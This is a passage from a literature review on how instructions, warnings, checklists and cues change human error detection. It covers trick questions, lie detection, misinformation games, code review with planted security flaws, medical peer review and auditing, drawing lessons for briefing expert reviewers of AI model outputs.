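Missed errors also affect what people later appear to know. Bottoms and colleagues found that people who overlooked an error were more likely to use it in later answers. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, students gave the wrong name on a later knowledge test 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in a distorted question, and 2.7% if they had seen the undistorted version. Researchers who discard questions that people fail on such a test will therefore also discard some errors that people knew enough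 to catch. The same could happen in an experiment that tests experts' knowledge after they review flawed outputs.

Hard-to-read print appears to help people notice distorted questions but make them less likely to answer undistorted ones correctly, though the evidence is thin. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reports an experiment in which 32 undergraduates answered one question of each kind, printed in either a clear black font or a grey script. Six of the 15 students with the grey script noticed the problem with Moses, against one of the 17 with the clear font. But only eight of the 15 correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, against 15 of the 17. Those who did not name Switzerland said they did not know or named another country. None of them called the question distorted, so the harm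 was fewer correct answers, not false alarms in the strict sense.

A second experiment with 60 students showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A related finding, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve counterintuitive maths problems, is also open to doubt. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect.

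### Suspecting lies

Police investigators' suspicion comes from training and experience rather than from written instructions. *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) compared 44 investigators with 20 students trained in interrogation techniques and 20 untrained students. Each participant was told that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying, then watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime. People with more training and experience were more likely to judge suspects deceitful, but were no better at telling liars from truthful suspects. The investigators were also more confident than the students.

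Investigators differ from students in many ways besides training, and people who join the police may be more suspicious to begin with. Kassin and Fong reduced this problem in an earlier experiment by randomly assigning observers to training or no training. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) reports that the trained observers were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones. The training probably failed because it taught people to rely on cues, such as averted gaze, that do not reliably indicate lying. The equivalent mistake in a brief asking reviewers to find flaws would be to list warning signs that are just as common in sound outputs as in flawed ones.

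Kassin and colleagues also tested whether investigators are suspicious of all statements or only of claims of innocence. They recorded prison inmates who either confessed to their real crime or invented a confession to someone else's. Fifty-seven investigators and 61 students judged ten of these confessions, half of them false. If a false confession counts as the flaw, the investigators had a hit rate of 33% and the students 54%. Their false-alarm rates were nearly the same, at 36% and 37%. The investigators therefore tended to presume guilt, which made them doubt denials and believe confessions.

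The investigators may have done badly because false confessions are much rarer in their work than in the experiment. Kassin and colleagues therefore told another 20 investigators that exactly half of the confessions were false. These investigators identified 47% of the false confessions on video, compared with 26% for those who weren't told. They also rejected 50% of the true confessions, compared with 42% for the uninformed group, though this difference was not reliable. Knowing the correct proportion removed most of the investigators' bias towards believing confessions, but they still did no better than guessing, and rated their confidence at 7 out of 10 on average.

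Other experimenters have aroused suspicion more directly. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2015 experiment by Lee, Kim and Schwarz in which a fishy smell reduced the Moses illusion ("fishy" also means suspicious in English), though a lower criterion alone could explain that. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that, in a study by Clayton and colleagues (2020), a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Of all these interventions, the warning is the most similar to asking reviewers to find flaws without telling them what to look for.

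### Training people to spot misinformation

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined two online games meant to help people recognise misinformation. In *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes playing a producer of fake news and practise six techniques, such as impersonation and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Earlier researchers asked people to rate true and false news items before and after playing, and often took lower belief in the false items as a sign of success. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five of the earlier papers, using the full rating scale to calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and B″D.

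One of the papers, by Basol and colleagues (2020), compared *Bad News* with the puzzle game *Tetris*. Participants rated 18 false items and three true ones, but the paper left out the results for the true items. Among the 96 people who played *Bad News*, the AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.75 after it, not a reliable change. B″D rose from 0.07 to 0.24. (Here a higher value means people were more willing to call items false, the reverse of its meaning in the Moses experiments.) Neither measure changed reliably among the people who played *Tetris*. *Bad News* therefore made its players more sceptical of news in general, with no clear gain in their ability to tell true from false.

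The largest dataset seems to show the opposite, but it included only two true items. Among 13,564 players of *Bad News*, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 and belief in the true items hardly changed. Those items, on Brexit and on Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, had been in the news for months, and their average reliability rating was already 6.1 out of 7 before the game. Greater suspicion may have looked like better discrimination because it could do little to lower belief in such familiar facts.

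The same problem could arise in a comparison of review instructions. If the flawed outputs were unfamiliar proofs with subtle errors and the clean controls were famous textbook proofs, experts told to look for flaws might raise few false alarms because they recognised the controls. Clean controls need to be about as unfamiliar and difficult as the flawed outputs.

The *Go Viral!* results also show why a control group is necessary. In one study, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, a reliable improvement, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group. Much of the players' gain may therefore have come from something other than the game, such as practice with the ratings.

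Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that people became better at telling true from false news when anti-misinformation games included exercises with feedback. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the games themselves improve this ability or only make people more sceptical. Expert reviewers might benefit more from practising on outputs with known errors and then seeing the right answers than from a stronger warning to be careful.

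### From short questions to long outputs

Records of real reviews show which errors the reviewers reported, but seldom which errors they missed or whether they knew enough to catch them. The Moses experiments include a knowledge test, so they can distinguish people who lacked the knowledge to catch an error from people who had it but didn't notice the error. They also compare correct and distorted versions of the same question, so differences in topic difficulty cannot explain a difference between the two.

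Within their own field, experts miss fewer errors than undergraduates do. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors in questions from both subjects. The graduate students missed errors less often in their own subject, but they still missed some. People also miss errors in longer texts, even when they check every sentence. A psychologist writing in The Conversation describes experiments in which people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

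Experts who review model outputs have more ways to check their suspicions than the people in these experiments had. The students in the Moses experiments usually responded within about five seconds, and people who watch a suspect have only weak cues to judge by. A mathematician can rework a doubtful step or try it with numbers, and a programmer can run the code. If an instruction to look for flaws prompts experts to make such checks, it could improve their discrimination by more than one would expect from the laboratory results.

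An instruction to look for errors may also help by making people read more completely, but this matters little when the whole item is a single sentence. In an earlier experiment by Reder and Kusbit, which Kamas and colleagues summarise, people spent at least as long on the wrong name when they missed it as when they noticed it, so they had read the word and still accepted it. An expert checking a 50-step proof, however, may never read the faulty line closely.

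## Experiments with code reviewers and scientific peer reviewers

A code change or a scientific paper resembles a model output more closely than a one-sentence question does, and its reviewers usually work in the field. Several teams have planted errors in code or papers and varied what reviewers knew before or during the review. Most of these teams used only flawed items, so their results provide a good deal of evidence about hits but very little about false alarms.

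### One code change and four briefs

In code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change before it is added to a shared program. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users of a web service. Most of the developers were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience.

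The change contained two planted security flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the query and the user's private data to a log file. The program also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task in advance found both flaws.

Each developer received one of four briefs at random:

- No special instruction: take the review as seriously as possible, and assume that the code compiles and passes its tests.
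- Security focus: the same, plus a statement that the researchers were interested in security issues and a definition of a vulnerability.
- General checklist: the security brief plus 22 questions to work through, two of which related to the planted flaws.
- Tailored checklist: the security brief plus only the seven questions that were relevant to this change.

| Brief | Developers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
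|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security focus | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| General checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that developers with any of the three security briefs were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. Without a special instruction, 8 of 33 developers found at least one flaw (odds of 8/25, or 0.32). With a security brief, 84 of 117 did (odds of 84/33, or 2.55). The odds rose eightfold, but the share of developers who found a flaw only tripled, from 24% to 72%.

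Counting each flaw separately gives a somewhat larger effect. Developers without a special instruction caught 8 of a possible 66 flaws (12%), while those with the plain security brief caught 44 of 82 (54%), a hit rate about 4.4 times as high. This gain is much larger than any produced by changing the wording or print in the Moses experiments.

The experiment compares an open-ended review with a targeted one, rather than a fully holistic review with a targeted one, because programmers expect to look for defects in a code review even when the brief doesn't mention them. The result suggests that many reviewers know enough to catch a flaw but don't look for that kind of flaw unless asked. A similar instruction also affects people who write code. The paper describes experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 20 computer science students received a task that did not mention security, and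 none of them stored passwords securely. Of 20 students whose task asked for a secure solution, 12 provided at least some protection.

The developers' explanations suggest that they missed flaws for more than one reason. Among those who missed the logging flaw and had received no special instruction, nine answers mentioned focusing on something other than security, such as readability. A security brief could help these developers tell flawed code from sound code by making them look for security flaws. But three developers said finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would assess security. For reviewers like these, the brief may mainly change what they consider worth reporting.

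It is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from a lower criterion, because the developers never saw a sound version of the code and the paper does not report false alarms. A hit required a remark that identified the vulnerability, so developers could not score one by simply calling the code insecure. Still, the published results do not rule out that discrimination stayed the same. In that case, on the equal-variance model, the rise in the hit rate from 12% to 54% would mean that a false-alarm rate of 1% on comparable sound passages rose to about 14%.

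The experiment also could not test whether the security briefs made developers overlook other defects, because Braz and colleagues had removed every other problem they could find from the code. This limitation matters for model outputs, which may contain several kinds of error at once.

Dropout is a lesser concern. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish, and the researchers excluded 15 more, in some cases for ignoring the checklist. Dropout is unlikely to explain the difference between 12% and 54%, but it could affect the much smaller differences among the three security briefs.

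### What checklists add

Even the tailored checklist added surprisingly little to the plain security brief, although a checklist is the most detailed form of targeted instruction. The hit rate for the MD5 flaw was 7 percentage points higher with the tailored checklist than with the brief (95% confidence interval roughly −13 to 28), and the hit rate for the logging flaw was the same with both. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit from the checklist.

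Lack of knowledge is part of the explanation. A question about the strength of the hashing algorithm does not help a reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong, and one developer with a checklist had judged it a good choice. Others already had the knowledge and said they noticed the flaw before they reached the relevant question. The checklist seems to have helped mainly developers between these extremes, such as one who remembered the problem with MD5 only after reading the question. A few read the checklist only after the review, or ignored it. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 considered it helpful.

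Older experiments also give mixed results. Most concern formal inspections, a procedure dating from the 1970s in which reviewers prepare separately and then meet to discuss the defects. Braz and colleagues summarise four comparisons between checklists and unguided reading. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist reported more real issues and half as many false ones. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference between the two methods among students who worked in different places. Porter and colleagues, and Lanubile and Visaggio, also found no significant difference in the number of defects that people detected in software requirements.

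False positives fell by half, contrary to the prediction that more separate checks produce more false alarms. Perhaps a specific question clarifies what counts as a defect, so reviewers report fewer matters of taste. That would help expert re-grading, where reviewers often disagree about the threshold for a flaw. But the result comes from a single experiment with undergraduates, and current code review is less structured than the inspections of that period.

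### A second look after a warning

A year earlier, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had tested a vaguer prompt. Without mentioning security, they asked 146 developers to review a change to a program that managed employees' holidays. The code had one of two vulnerabilities. The first was textbook SQL injection, in which the code inserts text from the user directly into a database command, allowing an attacker to add commands of their own. The second was that the code accepted a negative number that worked to the user's advantage. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only with unusual inputs.

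After the review, the researchers defined "vulnerability" for the developers and told them the code contained one, but not what kind. Developers who thought they had missed it could look again.

| | SQL injection (80 developers) | Negative number (66 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

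Of the 80 developers who had missed the vulnerability, 20 found it on the second attempt, after being told that the code definitely contained one. Some of them might have found it without this warning, and the study had no comparison group that simply read the code again to test this. The warning was also much stronger than an honest brief for re-grading model outputs could be, since most sets of outputs include some sound ones.

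Even when they knew the code contained a flaw, 60 developers failed to find it in fewer than 150 lines. Those who missed the negative number often blamed inattention or said they had focused on other aspects of the code. Those who missed the SQL injection often cited a lack of knowledge.

The developers who succeeded on the second attempt gave two kinds of explanation. For the SQL injection, 13 answers mentioned needing a reminder to think about security, and three mentioned a lack of confidence. The developers who lacked confidence had noticed the issue the first time but were not sure it was a problem until they read the warning, which made them more willing to report it without changing their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. If these accounts are accurate, the warning worked mostly by redirecting attention and to a lesser extent by lowering the threshold for reporting a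 problem.

The warning also led some developers to the wrong answer. In eight cases, developers who never found the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Reviewers who know that an error exists may stop at the first suspicious thing they find, and a yes/no count would record that as a hit.

Only 76 of the 146 developers found the ordinary bug in the first review, and none of those who looked again reported it for the first time. A warning about security may narrow attention, but it is equally possible that the developers saw no reason to mention an ordinary bug when asked about a vulnerability.

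### Whether a hint hides other errors

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested more directly whether drawing reviewers' attention to one kind of bug makes them miss others. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes, and all were asked to find as many defects as possible and to ignore style and design. Each change contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, presented as an earlier reviewer's, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind.

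In the first change, the comment was about a crash that occurs when a method receives an empty value (a "null") as input. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume another part of the program has already done so. In the second change, the comment was about a wrong result for an unusual input, which reviewers usually check for.

| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without the comment |
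|---|---|---|
| First change: another null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: another wrong-result bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first of these differences was statistically reliable. The comment raised the hit rate fivefold for a kind of bug reviewers normally neglect, and made no clear difference for a kind they already look for. A targeted instruction is therefore likely to be most useful when it specifies something experts don't usually check. If mathematicians already check the direction of every inequality, telling them to do so will help little.

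Spadini and colleagues conclude that the comments reminded reviewers of neglected bugs without distracting them from others. The evidence that the comments did not distract reviewers is weaker. In both changes, developers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug less often than the rest did. Across the two changes, the rates were 63% (27 of 43) and 71% (30 of 42). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so a moderate loss remains possible. A developer who uses targeted briefs would do well to check for it.

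The researchers classified every remark that did not identify a planted bug as outside the study's scope, so this experiment has no count of false alarms either.

### Surprising and unsurprising results

Reviewers also decide for themselves when to look harder, and an unexpected result might prompt them to. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this with candidates for research jobs at the World Bank. The candidates were checking their own analysis, but a reviewer might have to notice the same mistake.

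Each candidate estimated the effect of a teaching programme on test scores in two states. The documentation stated that 99 in the data meant a missing score. Candidates who overlooked this and treated 99 as a real score found a clear benefit in one state and clear harm in the other, when the true effect in both was about zero. They had just read about six studies of similar programmes, all with positive results, so harm should have surprised them. The order of the two states was random.

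Among 788 candidates who had shown that they could run the analysis, 7.8% noticed the problem straight away when the mistaken result was expected, and 8.8% when it was surprising. The researchers had planned this comparison, and the difference was well within the range of chance. They then added an unplanned comparison, based on candidates who noticed the problem only in the second state. Combining the two gave an estimated effect of 1.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.051). The paper's statement that people are "almost 20% more likely" to detect errors behind unexpected results is based on this combined estimate.

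The evidence that surprise has an effect is therefore borderline, and the effect is small in absolute terms. More than nine in ten candidates missed the mistake at first whatever the result looked like, even though they were competing for a job. More skilled coders noticed it more often, but there was no sign that the result influenced them less. If surprise prompts so little checking, reviewers probably cannot rely on sensing that something looks wrong, and an explicit instruction to check could help more.

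AI-written code may get even less checking. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites work by Ji and colleagues, who report that developers trust such code too readily, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

 

Reviewers given an ordinary brief might therefore miss more flaws in AI-written code than reviewers did in Braz and colleagues' Java change, and a security brief might improve detection more. It is harder to decide how suspicious reviewers should be, because estimates of how often such code is flawed vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises one study in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests, and another that detected at least one known type of weakness in 12% of the Python files attributed to AI tools in public repositories.

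Scientific reviewers also appear to search selectively for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend it for publication. Their overall impression of the paper may have influenced how hard they looked for errors. A correct final answer or a confident style could have the same effect on reviewers of model outputs, and asking them to judge overall quality gives them little reason to resist it.

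### Planted errors in medical papers

The largest experiment on error detection in peer review took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They sent the papers to about 600 of the journal's reviewers over several months, with the journal's standard guidance. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. They wrote a report and recommended acceptance, revision or rejection, so they combined a search for errors with an overall verdict.

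The peer reviewers missed most of the errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that they found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments.

After the first paper, a third of the reviewers attended a one-day workshop and another third received a self-taught course. Both covered what the editors wanted and how to appraise a randomised trial. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. The trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers).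 They did not spend measurably longer on the review.

About six months after the training, the self-taught group still recommended rejection more often than untrained reviewers (91% against 74%). The trained groups' advantage in errors found had shrunk, to 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71 for untrained reviewers, and was no longer significant after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier performance, though some advantage probably remained. A 2023 review of ten trials, summarised in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, estimates that trained reviewers find 0.55 more errors out of nine (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). That estimate comes from one trial with 418 reviewers, which is almost certainly the third round of the *BMJ* experiment and therefore not independent confirmation.

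The rise in rejections is weak evidence of better judgement, because every paper in the trial deserved rejection. The number of planted errors found is better evidence of detection, since reviewers had to identify each one. But the researchers did not report how many unfounded criticisms the reviews contained, so training may have made reviewers stricter as well as better at finding errors.

Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of them identified the biased randomisation, while for every paper fewer than 40% of the others did. Finding errors surely leads to some rejections, but a reviewer who dislikes a paper early on may also search for errors to justify rejecting it. Or reviewers who know more about trials, or who read more carefully, may tend both to find more errors and to reject more papers. The researchers assigned training at random,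 but not verdicts, so we cannot use the trial to distinguish between these explanations.

Asking for an overall verdict may also lead reviewers to stop searching early, since it gives them no reason to continue after the first fatal error. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. If so, the average of about three errors understates how many they could have found. For expert re-grading, this matters little if the developer wants only a correct verdict on each output, but much more if the developer wants a complete list of errors, for example to see which kinds ordinary raters miss.

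Some reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published work. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder.

Lighter prompts seem to achieve even less than training. Two trials in the Cochrane review, covering 421 manuscripts, tested emails that reminded peer reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items reported adequately in the papers rose by only two percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 6). This outcome measures detection only indirectly, because it also depends on what authors did with the reviews. Still, it suggests that reminding experts about a long standard checklist has much less effect than asking them to look for one neglected kind of problem.

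### Paying reviewers to find errors

Peer reviewers mostly assess whether a study is sound and important enough to publish. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue that peer review was never designed to catch errors. Their ERROR project at the University of Bern pays experts to search influential published papers for mistakes. Reviewers can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that increases with the seriousness of the errors they find, according to Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*.

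The project completed its first review in May 2024. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* interviews the reviewer, the psychologist Russell Poldrack, and the paper's only author, the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The paper was about a task that measures how people suppress a response. Poldrack concentrated on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked 10% of them. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some relevant papers that Wessel had overlooked and some values he had copied incorrectly. None of these affected the paper's results.

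Poldrack described the work as "totally different" from ordinary peer review. He was checking closely whether what Wessel had done was correct, not looking for weaknesses in the design or interpretation. The instruction to find flaws therefore changed which errors he looked for as well as how carefully he looked. An expert given this instruction might catch a wrong number that a peer reviewer would never check, but not mention a questionable design.

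One review cannot show how many more errors this approach finds, because nobody gave the same paper to a second expert with an ordinary brief. Authors must also agree to take part, so the papers may be more carefully prepared than average. The bonus gives reviewers a reason to report doubtful errors, although a fixed fee for the review should weaken that incentive. The project had 12 more reviews under way in mid-2024 and, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, aimed to cover 100 papers in four years.

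After the review, Wessel had his trainees check every study in the survey again, and they found further mistakes but also introduced new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error somewhere without anyone noticing. Dementia Researcher reports that he also estimated, from a simulation, a 96% chance that at least one error had survived the project's review. Even a paper that has been through a paid search for errors may therefore be unsuitable as an error-free control.

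## Experiments with auditors

Auditors check a company's financial statements before investors and lenders rely on them. This work resembles expert re-grading in that the documents are long and well presented, most are sound, and needless investigation wastes time and money. Auditors also work under written standards for how suspicious they should be, and researchers have tried several ways to make them more suspicious. Some of these experiments included sound items as well as flawed ones, so unlike most experiments with code reviewers and peer reviewers, they provide evidence about false alarms.

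### How much suspicion the standards require

Auditors are supposed to practice "professional skepticism". In a 2009 review, the accounting researcher Mark Nelson discussed two versions of it. Under neutral skepticism, auditors assume neither honesty nor dishonesty in managers before seeing the evidence. Under presumptive doubt, they assume managers may be dishonest until evidence shows otherwise.

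The American standards use neutral wording. Hong and Shields (2022), in *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?*, quote the rule that an auditor "neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty".

The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, has recently become less trusting without adopting presumptive doubt. IAASB (2025), a summary by the staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, describes a revision that applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The board made four main changes to the wording on skepticism:

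- The old standard told auditors to remain skeptical whatever their past experience of the managers' honesty. The board deleted the mention of past experience, so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".
- It deleted a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise.
- It added a duty to stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit.
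- It added a requirement that checks for fraud should neither favour evidence that supports management nor exclude evidence that contradicts it.

Some commenters on the draft wanted the board to go further and introduce a "suspicious mindset", with verbs such as "challenge". According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the board refused because this would blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one. It also left unchanged the general permission to accept documents as genuine, which is in a different standard, ISA 200, and deferred that issue to a later project.

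Auditing experts disagreed about how these phrases affect an auditor's thinking. Some respondents argued that mentioning past honesty reminds auditors to set it aside, while the board thought the mention might distract them from the current audit. Accounting firms feared that deleting the sentence about documents would seem to create a new duty, while regulators wanted to delete it from ISA 200 as well.

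In signal detection terms, presumptive doubt should lower an auditor's criterion, because the auditor expects more dishonesty. Neutral skepticism is harder to translate. Taken literally, it means giving dishonesty a 50% chance, which is far too high if most managers are honest. Hong and Shields suggest a more workable reading, in which a neutral auditor cares equally about catching misstatements and leaving sound accounts alone. Such an auditor can still expect few misstatements. Telling expert reviewers to "keep an open mind" is ambiguous in the same way, and stating the expected share of flawed outputs would remove the ambiguity.

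### Dispositions and expectations

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared the two attitudes among 96 auditors at a large Dutch firm, from seniors (who supervise junior staff) to partners. Each auditor completed the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale, which represented neutral skepticism, and a reverse-scored scale of trust in other people, which represented presumptive doubt. The auditors then judged a case in which the company's internal controls posed either a higher or a lower risk.

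Distrust of other people predicted auditors' skeptical judgements better than the Hurtt scale did, especially when risk was higher. Auditing standards call for more skepticism at higher risk, so Quadackers and colleagues conclude that the findings support presumptive doubt.

However, the study offers little guidance on how to word a brief, because the researchers measured the auditors' existing attitudes and did not assign instructions. An auditor who distrusts people in general may differ from colleagues in many other ways, and an instruction to be distrustful might not have the same effect as a lasting disposition.

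The outcome measured was also skepticism rather than accuracy. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, note that researchers commonly measure skepticism by how high auditors rate the risk of misstatement and how much evidence they demand. An auditor who suspects every company would score very high on this measure. Distrustful people would be expected to score higher on it, and the result does not show that they are right more often.

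Another experiment, reported in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, varied what professional auditors expected. Some received an assessment that the risk of fraud was low, some received one that it was moderate or high, and a control group received none. Auditors with the low assessment were less skeptical than the control group, and those with the higher assessments were more skeptical, except that the high assessment made no difference among seniors. If expert reviewers respond in the same way, telling them that a model is reliable may lower their skepticism more easily than telling them it is unreliable raises it. This experiment also measured how skeptical the auditors were, not how many of their judgements were correct.

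### A cue to deception

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) measured accuracy on both fraudulent and sound companies. The 31 participants were current or retired audit professionals with an unusually high average of 24 years' experience, and 22 of them were partners or directors. There was still reason to expect them to struggle, because the paper cites two earlier studies in which fewer than half of audit partners detected fraud that researchers had planted in case materials.

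Hobson and colleagues used real conference calls from 2007 in which the chief executives of ten companies answered questions from financial analysts. Five companies later restated their results, and the restatement either involved fraud or led to an investigation by regulators or a class-action lawsuit. The other five had similar financial risk scores but no such history. Each auditor judged four companies, using financial statements and a transcript of about seven minutes of the call, in some cases with the audio. The auditors noted "red flags", meaning remarks that seemed suspicious or needed investigation, and then decided whether fraud was more likely than not.

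A random half of the auditors also read a short passage explaining that people often feel uncomfortable when they say something they know to be untrue, a state called cognitive dissonance. The passage described this discomfort as a useful cue for detecting deception in such calls, but not how it shows in speech. After each verdict, these auditors rated how much dissonance the executive had felt.

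The 31 auditors made 124 judgements. The researchers dropped three of these because the auditor already knew of financial improprieties at the company.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud companies judged fraudulent (hits) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| Other companies judged fraudulent (false alarms) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| All companies judged correctly | 37 of 59 (63%) | 44 of 62 (71%) |
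| Fraud-related sentences flagged | 48 of 224 (21%) | 78 of 241 (32%) |
| Other sentences flagged | 101 of 636 (16%) | 113 of 739 (15%) |

The paper emphasises the rise in detection from 43% to 70%, but false alarms also rose. Under the equal-variance model, d′ increased from about 0.8 to 1.1 and c fell from about 0.6 to almost zero. With so few verdicts, chance could easily explain the change in d′, but it would not usually produce a change in c this large.

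The paper's own tests support the same conclusion. The cue had no reliable effect on accuracy over all companies (*p* = 0.54), but its effect depended on the type of company (*p* = 0.05). Accuracy rose on fraud companies and fell, though not reliably, on the others, a pattern that a lower criterion alone would produce.

Hobson and colleagues considered whether the cue had merely made auditors more inclined to suspect fraud. They rejected this explanation partly because the rise in false alarms was not statistically significant. But with 29 verdicts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to an increase of about 32. The data are therefore compatible with a large increase in false alarms about sound companies.

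The sentence-level results are better evidence that the cue improved discrimination. A member of the research team and groups of students classified each sentence from the five fraud companies by whether it concerned the subject of the later fraud, without knowing which auditors had received the cue. Auditors with the cue flagged more of the fraud-related sentences than auditors without it, but no more of the others, so d′ was about 0.6 with the cue and 0.2 without it. Both groups also wrote about the same amount on red flags in sound companies (an average of 169 characters with the cue and 170 without). If the cue had only made auditors more suspicious, they would probably have raised more doubts about sound companies and unrelated sentences too.

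The cue seems to have helped auditors find the passages that deserved attention, but its benefit for their final verdicts is less certain. Even the sentence-level evidence is not conclusive, because the test of whether the cue affected the two kinds of sentence differently gave *p* = 0.06. Auditors with the cue still left two-thirds of the fraud-related sentences unmarked.

### Why the cue was more than a call for suspicion

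All the auditors in this experiment had instructions to look for red flags, and all knew that half of the companies in the pool had restated their earnings because of fraud. Yet those without the cue judged only 31% of the companies fraudulent and missed more than half of the real frauds. The experiment therefore compares a general search for problems with a search guided by a specific sign. It does not test what happens when auditors change from an overall judgement to a search for errors.

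The cue was probably more reliable in this experiment than it would have been with randomly selected companies. The researchers used an automated measure of dissonance in the executives' voices to choose eight of the ten companies, so that the fraudulent and sound ones differed on it as much as possible. In the other two, the pattern was reversed. It is also unclear how the auditors used the cue, because those who heard the audio did no better than those who only read the transcript.

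Reviewers can't hear unease in a model's written output, but the text could contain other signs of error. For example, a brief might tell mathematicians that models often write "clearly" before an unjustified step. This advice would help only if the word were more common at faulty steps. Otherwise it would mislead reviewers, much as police training misled people who were judging suspects.

The same prompt did not help audit students. They judged 47% of fraud companies correctly with it and 50% without it, according to a footnote in Hobson and colleagues' paper. A University of Illinois account of the study reports that students who received the prompt still did no better than chance. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, concluded that people need experience and ability for the prompt to work.

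That reading is plausible, and it would be encouraging for expert re-grading, where reviewers know their field. But the students were in a separate experiment, and they differed from the veterans in age as well as knowledge. Hobson and colleagues cite evidence that people are best at recognising emotions between the ages of 40 and 60. Knowledge would presumably matter more than age for a cue about inequality signs.

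### Asking about honesty or about dishonesty

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015), in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, tested whether people check more or less carefully when asked "How likely is this manager to be dishonest?" instead of "How likely is this manager to be honest?" The two questions are equivalent, since the probabilities must add up to 100%.

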